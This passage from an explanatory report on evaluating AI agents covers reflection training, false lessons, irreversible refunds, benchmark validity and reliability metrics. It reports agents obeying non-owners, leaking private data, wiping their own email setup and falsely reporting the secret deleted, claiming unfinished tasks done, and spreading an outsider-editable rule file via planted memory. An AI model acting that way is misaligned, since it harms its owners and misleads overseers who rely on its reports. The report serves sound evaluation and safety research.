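In a second type, the model restarts the whole task with the rule. In a third, a simulated user points out the mistake.

The table compares methods that all use Qwen3-8B. The first column of scores averages five tool-use benchmarks, and the second covers tasks with faulty tools or difficult users.

| Method | Ordinary benchmarks | AgentNoiseBench |
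|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion, without training | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| EnvScaler, trained in many environments | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| NoisyAgent, trained with disturbances | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |

Reflexion raised scores slightly on average, but its results were inconsistent. On customer service tasks, it raised the score by 8.3 points with working tools and by 3.1 with faulty ones. On the delivery, shop and travel tasks, it lowered the score by 4.6 points with working tools and raised it by 4.5 with faulty ones. These results don't support a general claim that reflection helps or hurts when tools fail.

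Agent-Reflex scored 45.9 on the noisy customer service tasks, compared with EnvScaler's 27.1, but it is hard to say how much of that gap came from reflection. Removing the examples of local repair lowered its score only to 41.3, and removing either of the other two types lowered it less. The three types of example may partly substitute for one another, so these small drops don't show that reflection training as a whole contributed little.

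During training, Agent-Reflex had everything that reflection needs, including a checker and the ability to restore any earlier state. Once trained, the agent can attempt a recovery without either, which is an advantage over Reflexion. But the shop can't restore its bank balance after real refunds to produce training examples, so it would have to train the agent in a simulation and hope that the lessons carry over.

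### False lessons

Suppose after the double refund on order 4417, the agent writes a note: "If a refund times out, the payment failed. Send it again." The note is wrong because the first payment went through. But the agent has no failure signal, since the last result it saw was a success and few customers complain about being paid twice. If 60% of timed-out refunds really go through, following the note after the next 50 timeouts would pay about 30 customers twice, at a cost of $1,200.

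Wrong lessons are hard to unlearn when they stop the agent from collecting evidence against them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call always fails and never makes it again. The survey describes a safeguard that requires each lesson to cite specific episodes, such as three failures. This would block a rule based on one timeout, but a tool that fails 10% of the time will fail about three times in 30 calls, so the agent also needs to know how often the tool worked.

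*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how easily a model draws a bad lesson from a chance failure. Each of 256 invented situations had two tools for the same job and a log of their past results. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is no reason to switch. A model read about a run in which the better tool failed by chance, and the model then wrote a lesson. A new session of the same model saw the full log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

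Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. In one, Nakayashiki told the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. In the other, the instructions were the same after successes and failures, and the writer could conclude that nothing needed to change.

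| Model | Ordinary lesson | Judge the decision | Same instructions, change optional | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after an ordinary lesson. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance". False lessons of this simple kind are therefore avoidable, at least when the agent has a reliable log to check them against. Nakayashiki did not test agents without such a log.

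Some switches may have been reasonable. When the log had no information about whether failures were independent, a recent failure could have been a sign of a continuing outage. The effect was about 18 points in that case, and 4 points when the log included the information that failures were independent. The remedies were tested only on meaningless failures, so they might make an agent slower to learn that a tool has really broken.

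False lessons also appeared in Reflexion. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of GPT-3.5 playing 134 ALFWorld games and found 16 in which the agent kept writing nearly the same note. None of the 121 notes from those games named the right object. In one game, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent saw the correct task at the start of every attempt.

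When Dixit and colleagues erased the notes before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 games on the first try. With notes, those two games had taken seven and eight tries. The agent failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts. Dixit and colleagues attribute those failures to the difficulty of the games, but their table lists solving times of 2 to 14 attempts for the original runs with notes. If those times are right, the notes may have helped in some games. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object but still solved only two of the 16 games, so an accurate account of the task was not enough to solve the rest.

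More specific feedback seems to help. In ALFWorld, where the agent learned only that it had failed, it got stuck repeating itself in 32% of the games that required notes. On HumanEval, where tests show what went wrong, it got stuck on 4 of 23 problems (17%). The tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not fully explain the gap.

Another option is to have other models review each lesson. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the rejection, the agent might wrongly conclude that the order of its steps was the problem and save advice to reorder them and try again. The paper's method has other models write the lesson and requires unanimous approval before saving it. Reviewers who know the rules could catch this error. They would struggle to catch the double refund, because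 the timeout and confirmation in the transcript look like a failed payment followed by a successful one.

Finding and deleting a false lesson can restore performance. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's memory file contained the belief that it had to build towers by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. The agent's towers got taller after the researchers erased this belief. Erasing a useful technique from another agent's file made that agent worse at building towers, so wiping the whole memory would not be a good general solution.

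### When the action cannot be undone

In Reflexion's tests, a failed attempt wasted only time because the environment reset afterward. In the logs that Dixit and colleagues examined, 50 of the 134 games required at least one note. If those games had been refunds, up to 50 customers would have been handled incorrectly before the agent learned anything. Even a perfect lesson from order 4417 doesn't recover the extra $40. The agent can ask the customer to return it, but that is a new task with a different starting point, and she may refuse.

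With irreversible actions, success after several tries is therefore the wrong measure of reflection. A lesson's value is the difference it makes to first attempts at later tasks:

$$V = \Pr(\text{first attempt succeeds} \mid \text{lesson}) - \Pr(\text{first attempt succeeds} \mid \text{no lesson})$$

A false lesson makes $V$ negative, and so can a lesson about a tool that has since changed. Measuring $V$ requires running two copies of the agent on the same new tasks, one with the lesson and one without. For an action such as a refund, reflection is also more useful before the call than after it, because the agent can still check the ledger and decide not to pay.

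## What happens when several assumptions fail at once?

Most of the experiments described so far relax one assumption at a time. In a real shop, an order lookup can fail in the third week of a supplier dispute, the day after the provider upgrades the model. Measuring each problem separately may not predict how the agent handles all of them together.

Here is an invented example. The shop measures its agent's success rate in short and long runs, with working and faulty tools:

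| | Working tools | Faulty tools |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 90% | 80% |
| Long runs | 75% | 55% |

Faulty tools alone lower the agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, and long runs alone lower it to 75%. If the two losses added up, the success rate with both problems would be 65%. If each problem removed a fixed share of successes, it would be $0.90 \times \frac{80}{90} \times \frac{75}{90}$, or about 67%. The actual rate is 55%, lower than either prediction, so the two problems interact.

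A long run gives a fault more time to do harm. In a short run, an outdated order record causes an error in one refund before the reset removes the record. In a long run, the agent may copy the record into its notes and rely on it for weeks. Hostile text can persist in the same way, and Ding and colleagues point out that material planted in an agent's memory during one ordinary session can take effect long after the attacker has left. An injection test that resets after every episode would miss this, as would a long test with no hostile text. The Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle came from a similar interaction, between a harness update and long runs.

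Whether two problems count as interacting depends on the formula used to predict their combined effect. In the example, the odds of success are 9 to 1 with neither problem, 4 to 1 with faulty tools and 3 to 1 over long runs. If each problem multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, as in many statistical models, the odds with both would be $4 \times 3 / 9 \approx 1.33$ to 1. That is a success rate of 57%, close to the actual 55%. Researchers should therefore publish the success rate in every condition, rather than only reporting whether the problems interact.

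### The cost of testing every combination

Four assumptions that can each hold or fail give $2^4 = 16$ conditions. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, that is 8,000 episodes for one agent. Relaxing one assumption at a time takes only five conditions and 2,500 episodes, but it can't reveal interactions between them.

The runs for HAL, Princeton's agent leaderboard, cost about $1.84 each on average. At that price, 8,000 episodes would cost about $15,000. But half of the 16 conditions involve long runs. If each of those 4,000 episodes cost $20, as some of ReLiveGym's month-long simulations did, they alone would cost $80,000.

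Interactions also take more data to detect than simple differences. On the additive scale, the interaction in the example is a difference between two differences:

$$(0.55 - 0.75) - (0.80 - 0.90) = -0.10$$

The interaction estimate is affected by the noise in all four success rates. With 500 independent episodes per condition, its standard error is about 3.7 points, so a 10-point interaction would be fairly clear. With one run of each task, the standard error is 8.3 points, and the same interaction could easily be due to chance.

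This is why few studies measure interactions, and those that do usually cross only two factors. For example, ReliabilityBench combined reworded requests with tool faults, and ReLiveGym combined models with ways of deciding when to act.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

In real use, the assumptions can fail together without anyone arranging it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. Each agent had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, email and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave them ordinary requests and tried to break them.

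The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, wasted computing resources and damaged their owners' systems. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number mentioned in an email, but revealed it when asked for the whole email. Several agents also said they had finished a task when they had not.

In one incident, the problems combined. A researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret by email, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it repeatedly, it suggested resetting its whole email account, and the researcher agreed. The agent wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, but the agent could not use email until its owner reinstalled the software.

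The agent could have removed one message if it had had a working delete tool. If it had taken orders only from its owner, it would have had no reason to delete anything. In a benchmark, a reset would have restored the email software before the next task. The harm required a missing tool, an open environment and an agent able to break its own software.

In another case, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the outsider could edit later. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. This attack worked through the agent's memory and its contact with other agents, which are both absent from a test that uses one agent and resets it after each task.

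These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say that they did not aim to estimate rates, and that a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. Participants chose what to try, and several researchers failed to impersonate one agent's owner before someone succeeded. The paper does not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Eleven failures would be 22% of 50 attempts but about 1% of 1,000.

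The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to spread a malicious message to other agents, whether the instructions came in coded text, in an image or as fake system commands. The software was at an early stage, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. Better software would probably prevent some of the failures, but without a comparison group, the study can't show how much each weakness contributed.

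### Eight weeks of silent failures

Even without attackers, a combination of small faults can produce convincing false output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined eight weeks of failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to one user. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior. Wu still documented 22 incidents in which something was wrong but the automated indicators showed no problem.

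In four of these incidents, the system turned an error into a plausible account of something that had not happened. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behavior. One case developed as follows:

1. A malformed character in text collected from the web cut off a request to a language model.
2. The model service returned an error message.
3. A logging function sent the error to the place where the next program expected to find notes on the day's reading.
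4. A second model call, meant to find themes in those notes, received the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important repair was adding a single operator to the code to send diagnostic messages to a separate output. In another incident, the model call behind a weekly review failed. A backup program filled the review with leftover headings, and the status file recorded that the model had completed the task. The result looked normal enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

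People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output. Tests found almost none, partly by definition, because Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed. A review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, while the checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring. Most of the original checks were not designed to detect the kind of problem that occurred.

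Wu argues that the longest failures arose from interactions between simple components. For example, the agent once saved a note in a file whose name the software reserved for control signals. The note caused the model to answer every message with an acknowledgment code, which another component removed before delivery. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed. Testing 40 jobs separately leaves all 780 possible pairs untested.

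The study covered one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, an AI assistant that also helped build the system and draft the paper. Failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study are not counted. The 70% figure therefore can't be applied to other systems, but the incidents are concrete examples of interactions that would be hard to reproduce in a benchmark.

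### Do deployers restore the assumptions?

Many companies avoid these combinations by giving their agents less freedom. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 other systems in production or pilot use. Their findings match the assumptions of the early benchmarks surprisingly well:

| Assumption | What deployers do |
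|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Some keep an old model running because a newer one breaks their agent |
| Trusted tools | Some restrict agents to chosen document stores and simplified interfaces |
| Constrained environment | Some give agents read-only access or check their changes in a sandbox |
| Short execution | 68% of surveyed systems run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes |
| Correct grader | 74% of surveyed systems rely on people to check results |

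Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a structured workflow in which people set the sequence of tasks. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox. The sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, and many survey questions had few answers. The question about steps, for example, had answers for 60 systems, and the one about evaluation had answers for 31. All the data came from April to November 2025.

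Later evidence is consistent with this. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) uses an autonomy scale from 0 to 5 and found production use at level 1 in seven of the twelve companies it covers, level 2 in four and level 3 in one. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as reviewing code, and people or tests checked the results before anything else used them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, likewise reports that most production systems include points where a person can approve or redirect the agent. It treats autonomy as a setting of the harness that can vary by task or tool.

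Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage data instead of asking developers. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call on its own, without seeing the rest of the customer's system, so these figures are rough. If irreversible actions were spread evenly across calls, about 15% of 20-call episodes would contain at least one.

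In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it.

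Keeping people involved takes a lot of their time. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent in which an agent diagnoses problems with product recommendations and proposes changes, but a human operator decides whether to make them. Supporting a new line of business takes about three to six person-months of work, plus 40 to 80 hours of review a month. A company has a strong incentive to reduce that review as its agents improve.

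The surveys suggest that many real agents don't work alone in open environments, although critics of constrained benchmarks often assume they do. This makes a test of a few supervised steps more relevant than it first appears. If the shop's agent only looks up an order and drafts a refund for an employee to approve, a short test with reliable tools covers much of its work.

The match is still incomplete because a person who steps in after ten steps does not reset the database or the agent's memory, so mistakes can carry over into the next ten. Wu's assistant ran many short jobs, and its errors still spread from one to another. Employees also can't correct an out-of-date record if they see the same record as the agent.

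Supervision can also change which agent is best. Suppose one agent gets 90% of refunds right, and employees catch 80% of its mistakes. A second gets 85% right but shows its evidence clearly, so employees catch 95% of its mistakes. After review, 2% of the first agent's refunds are still wrong, compared with 0.75% of the second's. The first agent would score higher on a benchmark without employees, even though the second is better for this shop.

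### Do benchmark scores predict field results?

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) offers the most careful comparison of a coding benchmark with human standards. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests, along with human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this strictness.

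After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 points below the benchmark score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the original problem.

The agents may still be capable of acceptable work, since they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers can usually revise their code. The study covered three projects and five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because it used old issues and hypothetical decisions, it tests the grader more than it tests field performance.

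*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra et al., 2025) came closer to field conditions. The study randomly assigned different models to conversations on OpenHands, a platform where people use a coding agent for their own work, and asked users to rate the results. It covered 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, although users rated only about 5% of the sessions. It then compared differences in ratings with differences in scores on seven benchmarks, each matched to a similar kind of task.

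| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks on which the second model did better | 4 of 7, with one tie | 6 of 7 |
| Task types on which users preferred the second model | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Reported correlation between the two differences | 0.66 | −0.18 or −0.11 |

GPT-5 scored higher on most benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower overall. The largest disagreement was on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

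The correlations are weaker evidence than this reversal. The paper gives the second correlation as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in a table, but the seven pairs of figures in that table give about +0.30. With only seven pairs, even a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. In addition, the ratings measure satisfaction, which can depend on the agent's speed and manner as well as on correct code. They correlated only weakly (0.12) with whether the agent's code was pushed to a shared repository.

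A more realistic benchmark may help, but realism alone doesn't prove that its scores will carry over to deployment. *AlphaEval* (2026) built 94 tasks from companies' actual requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex, so the harness mattered a great deal. Average scores also ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources, so a company that wanted an agent to help with hiring would learn little from the overall score. *AlphaEval* did not measure how the same agents performed after deployment.

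*OWE-Bench* (2026) shows that scores on familiar cases can be a poor guide to performance on new cases that differ from them. Its agents do long engineering projects and can check their work on visible cases, but hidden cases determine the final score. Three of the strongest models averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. On five of the nine tasks whose visible and hidden cases were of the same kind, the gap was at most 3.1 points. Where the hidden cases tested something new, the gap was larger and the visible score was less useful for choosing the best attempt. On one task, every attempt got a perfect visible score, so that score couldn't be used to choose between them.

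What a test counts also affects which model ranks highest. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a simple test without any context and a public-service test ranked ten models similarly when both counted how much the agents produced. The institution choosing a model then checked the agents' files against its records and picked one of the least productive models, because none of that model's files contradicted the records or contained only boilerplate.

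Together, these studies suggest that a benchmark is most informative when its tasks resemble the real work and its grader applies the standard that users care about. They don't give a formula for converting a benchmark score into a success rate in real work. None of them measures the same agents both on a benchmark and in unsupervised real work, with the outcome checked independently in each.

For the other relaxations, even partial comparisons seem to be missing. Researchers have measured how agents handle injected tool faults, but apparently not whether those scores predict how the same agents handle real outages. They also don't appear to have checked whether scores on memory tests predict errors after months of use. A shop that knows its agent's score on each kind of test still can't calculate how often the agent will succeed when the problems occur together.

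## How can agents be evaluated without these assumptions?

The right evaluation depends on what someone wants to claim afterwards. Suppose the shop is considering replacing the model in its refund agent. A test with a restored database can show that the new model scores higher when everything else is held fixed, but it can't fully establish that customers will get fewer wrong refunds in real use.

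The table compares seven designs. The costs are rough illustrations for 100 short tasks, each run five times, at HAL's average of $1.84 per run. Costs for the last two designs are based on the assumption that an employee needs two minutes to check a refund.

| Design | What stays fixed | What varies | Claim it can support | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned baseline with one change | Everything but one part | That part, such as the model | The change raised or lowered the score under these conditions | 1,000 runs, $1,800 |
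| Repeated runs | The whole set-up | Chance | The agent can do the same task again and again | 2,000 runs at 20 per task, $3,700 |
| Component substitution | The tasks and the other components | Which model does one part of the work | Success depends more on one component than another | 2,000 runs for four versions, $3,700 |
| Replay | Recorded events and their timing | The agent's decisions | The agent would have handled this past period well | Up to $20 or more per month-long run, plus the recording |
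| Scheduled retesting | The tasks and the grader | Whatever changes over time | The score has or hasn't moved since the last test | 500 runs a month, $11,000 a year |
| Live trial | The two agents and the rule for assigning work | Customers, tools and everything else | One agent does better than the other in this shop | 33 hours to check 1,000 refunds, plus any mistakes |
| Monitored deployment | The rule for choosing what to check | Everything else | How often the agent's real work goes wrong | 7 hours a month to check 200 refunds, plus any mistakes |

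A controlled comparison can vary the software an agent uses instead of the model. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* describes a test of agents using different versions of a software library, with several models all run on identical hardware. Comparing runs with the same model and task shows how a new version of the library affects agents.

### Ten successes in a row

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task $k$ times in a row. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its pass^k with $k = 10$ is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

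The calculation goes wrong if the 90% is an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the shop's tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but the average chance of ten straight successes at the same task is

$$\frac{1 + 0.8^{10}}{2} \approx 0.55$$

If an agent always solved 90 tasks out of 100 and never solved the other ten, its pass^k would be 90%. Raising the average success rate to the power $k$ gives the lowest value of pass^k consistent with that average.

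If ten customers each bring a randomly chosen task, the pooled figure of 35% is the chance that the agent gets all ten right, however its successes are spread across tasks. A shop that handles a stream of different requests may care more about this number than about pass^k.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, show how far apart the two can be. They built a test system called ThinkingBox and ran 18 models on 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and insurance, with 20 attempts at each task. These are the results for six of the models:

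| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

The pooled calculation predicts that Opus 5 would pass all 20 attempts on only 0.03% of the tasks, but the model did so on 47.5%.

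An agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 20 attempts, so even a perfect score leaves some doubt about its reliability. The task counts are safer than the paper's pass^20 percentages, which seem to mix two formulas. For a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts, one formula gives $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, and the other gives zero.

### Grading what the agent left behind

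ThinkingBox restores the records before each attempt and compares the final database with the expected one. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the reason for this comparison with an example in which an agent tells a traveler it has added a request for a quiet room, but the request field in the booking is still empty. Anthropic likewise defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment, not what the agent reports.

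Grading the database catches many failures that a simpler check would miss. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and ended the conversation normally, so a grader that checked only for those two things would have passed the attempt. In 43%, the agent had made a change it shouldn't have made.

The comparison accepts any route to the right result, but it still relies on a correct answer key. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so at most 31 are impossible, and most of the tasks that Opus 5 never solved were solvable.

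The simulated customer, a language model, is another source of error. Its wording differs between attempts, so the 20 attempts are not exact repeats. In an audit of 19,390 of its messages, two other models flagged 6.3% for an unsupported or contradictory claim that could matter to the task, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

### Twelve measures of reliability

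An agent can also pass every repeat of a test and then fail when a customer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues, who ran the fault tests discussed earlier, therefore measured several kinds of reliability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

Each model attempted each task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers also wrote five rewordings of each task, and ran all the tasks with faults in 20% of tool calls and with changed interfaces. This comes to at least 2,292 runs per model, or about $4,200 at HAL's average price. The twelve measures fall into four groups:

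| Group | What it measures | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar resources | Outcomes varied for all models. The kinds of action were more stable than their order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, interface changes and rewording | Most models did well with faults and interface changes, but some were sensitive to rewording |
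| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better. It separated successes from failures better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

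For outcome consistency, let $p$ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of a single outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. The score is

$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

averaged over tasks. It is 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1, 0.36 when $p$ is 0.8, and 0 when $p$ is 0.5. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. Five runs also flatter an inconsistent agent. One that succeeds exactly half the time has a true score of 0, but it will score 0.2 on average, because chance moves its observed success rate away from one half.

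The predictability measures use the confidence that an agent reports after finishing a task. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use that confidence to decide which refunds to check. The researchers therefore measure both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. They combine the two in the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

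The safety score is 1 minus the rate of violations times their average severity. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three groups, and treat it as a separate requirement.

Their main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

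How the overall score is calculated explains part of this. Most models already scored near the maximum on faults and interface changes. If those two scores stay at 0.97 and the rewording score rises from 0.80 to 0.95, overall reliability rises by less than 0.02. Outcome consistency can also hide progress. A model that improves from 10% to 90% success on a task scores 0.64 both before and after.

The individual measures are therefore more informative than the average. On these measures, agents have improved much more in calibration and rule-following than in consistency. The study used one harness per benchmark and a language model to judge safety, so other set-ups could produce different results.

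### Will better models make these tests unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability will follow from capability, arguing that this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be certain of every answer and still be right. But two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail very differently. A shop can give employees the tasks that an agent always fails, but it has to check everything if the agent fails on different tasks each time.

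The ThinkingBox results support this reply. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average success, but GPT-5.4 was unpredictable on 334 tasks and Opus 5 on only 160. GPT-6 Astra was less accurate than GPT-5.4, yet it passed all 20 attempts on nearly twice as many tasks and failed all 20 on three times as many.

Results from the newer models also suggest that consistency can improve quickly. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, compared with 70 for Opus 4.6. But progress is uneven. GPT-5.6-sol passed only 82 every time, fewer than the older GPT-5.4. These counts measure only whether an agent can repeat a success, and the study did not deliberately add faults or reword requests.

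As agents become more accurate, reliability may be less of a worry for routine work, but verifying it will require longer tests. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one refund in 1,000 wrong, a shop would need to see it handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that more consistency isn't always better, since a brainstorming agent should produce different ideas each time. They suggest leaving out any measure that conflicts with the agent's purpose.

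### Changing the harness or one component

Repeated runs show how much a score varies within one set-up. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, studied what happens when the set-up changes. They moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness but kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria, then ran 15 models more than 400,000 times. Scores moved in both directions:

| Test | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
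|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

On τ-bench's retail tasks, the ranking of the two GPT models reversed. On the database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have scored higher because the shared harness uses structured tool calls, while the original harness extracted actions from text and often failed.

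This is strong evidence that scores depend on the whole set-up, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The shared harness changed the prompts, tool format and loop control all at once, and the original scores came from earlier reports. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have outscored GPT-4o mostly because the shared harness suited it better.

Agents with similar scores can also differ greatly in the steps and time they take. On AgentBench's shopping tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.5% and Llama-2-70B scored 54.9%, but Llama took five times as many steps and eight times as long.

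Differences in accuracy between harnesses sometimes come from the time limit. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide, describes an audit that kept an OpenAI model fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and replaced the Codex harness with Terminus-2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but the gap narrowed when agents had more time.

Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, used component substitution to find out which part of an agent's work matters most. They divided each turn into three jobs: planning (deciding whether to search for tools, use one or stop), selection (picking the tool) and execution (filling in the details of the call). Claude Opus 5.5 did all three in the baseline, and the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 then took over one job at a time.

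| Job given to Haiku | Success on 600 business tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Selection | 26% |
| Execution | 23% |
| Planning | 19% |

The text of the paper gives lower figures, from 29% with no substitution to 15% with Haiku planning, but the order is the same. With one run per task, the 4-point gap between planning and execution is about 1.7 unpaired standard errors, so the evidence that planning matters more than execution is only suggestive. The result also depends on how the researchers divided the work, because their planner writes the search queries and decides when to stop.

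Written guidance had a larger effect than any of these substitutions. With instructions for each business area, Opus rose from 33% to 55% and Haiku from 14% to 38%. The agents were also given the relevant tools instead of having to search for them, so the instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

### From recordings to real customers

Replay lets researchers test an agent on real events without affecting anyone. It works best when the agent's actions would not have changed those events, as with the news and market prices in ReLiveGym, the benchmark of month-long tasks. Replaying the shop's old conversations would work less well, because a recorded customer can't answer a question that nobody asked her at the time.

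Saving web pages has a similar limit. Zhu, Li and colleagues ran search tasks on both the live web and fixed copies, and the results differed substantially. They caution that the copies changed both which evidence was available and how the agent saw it, so the difference doesn't measure how unstable the web is.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because an agent's reliability can decline as the systems around it change. But if the shop's monthly score falls, the cause could be the model, the harness or a tool. Rerunning a saved version of the old set-up can help narrow down the cause, if the old model is still available.

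In a live trial, the shop would randomly assign each return to the old agent or the new one and have employees check the results. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair even if a tool fails during the trial, because the failure affects both agents. The comparison is no longer fair if the agents share a memory, since one could then act on the other's mistakes. Results from a quiet month also may not predict how the agents would perform in a busy December.

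Once the shop has chosen an agent, it can keep checking a random sample of its work. If the shop waited for complaints, it would miss the double refunds, which few customers report. But changes take longer to detect with a small sample. Suppose the shop checks 200 refunds a month and investigates if six or more are wrong. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, the shop would have only about a 55% chance of noticing in the first month.

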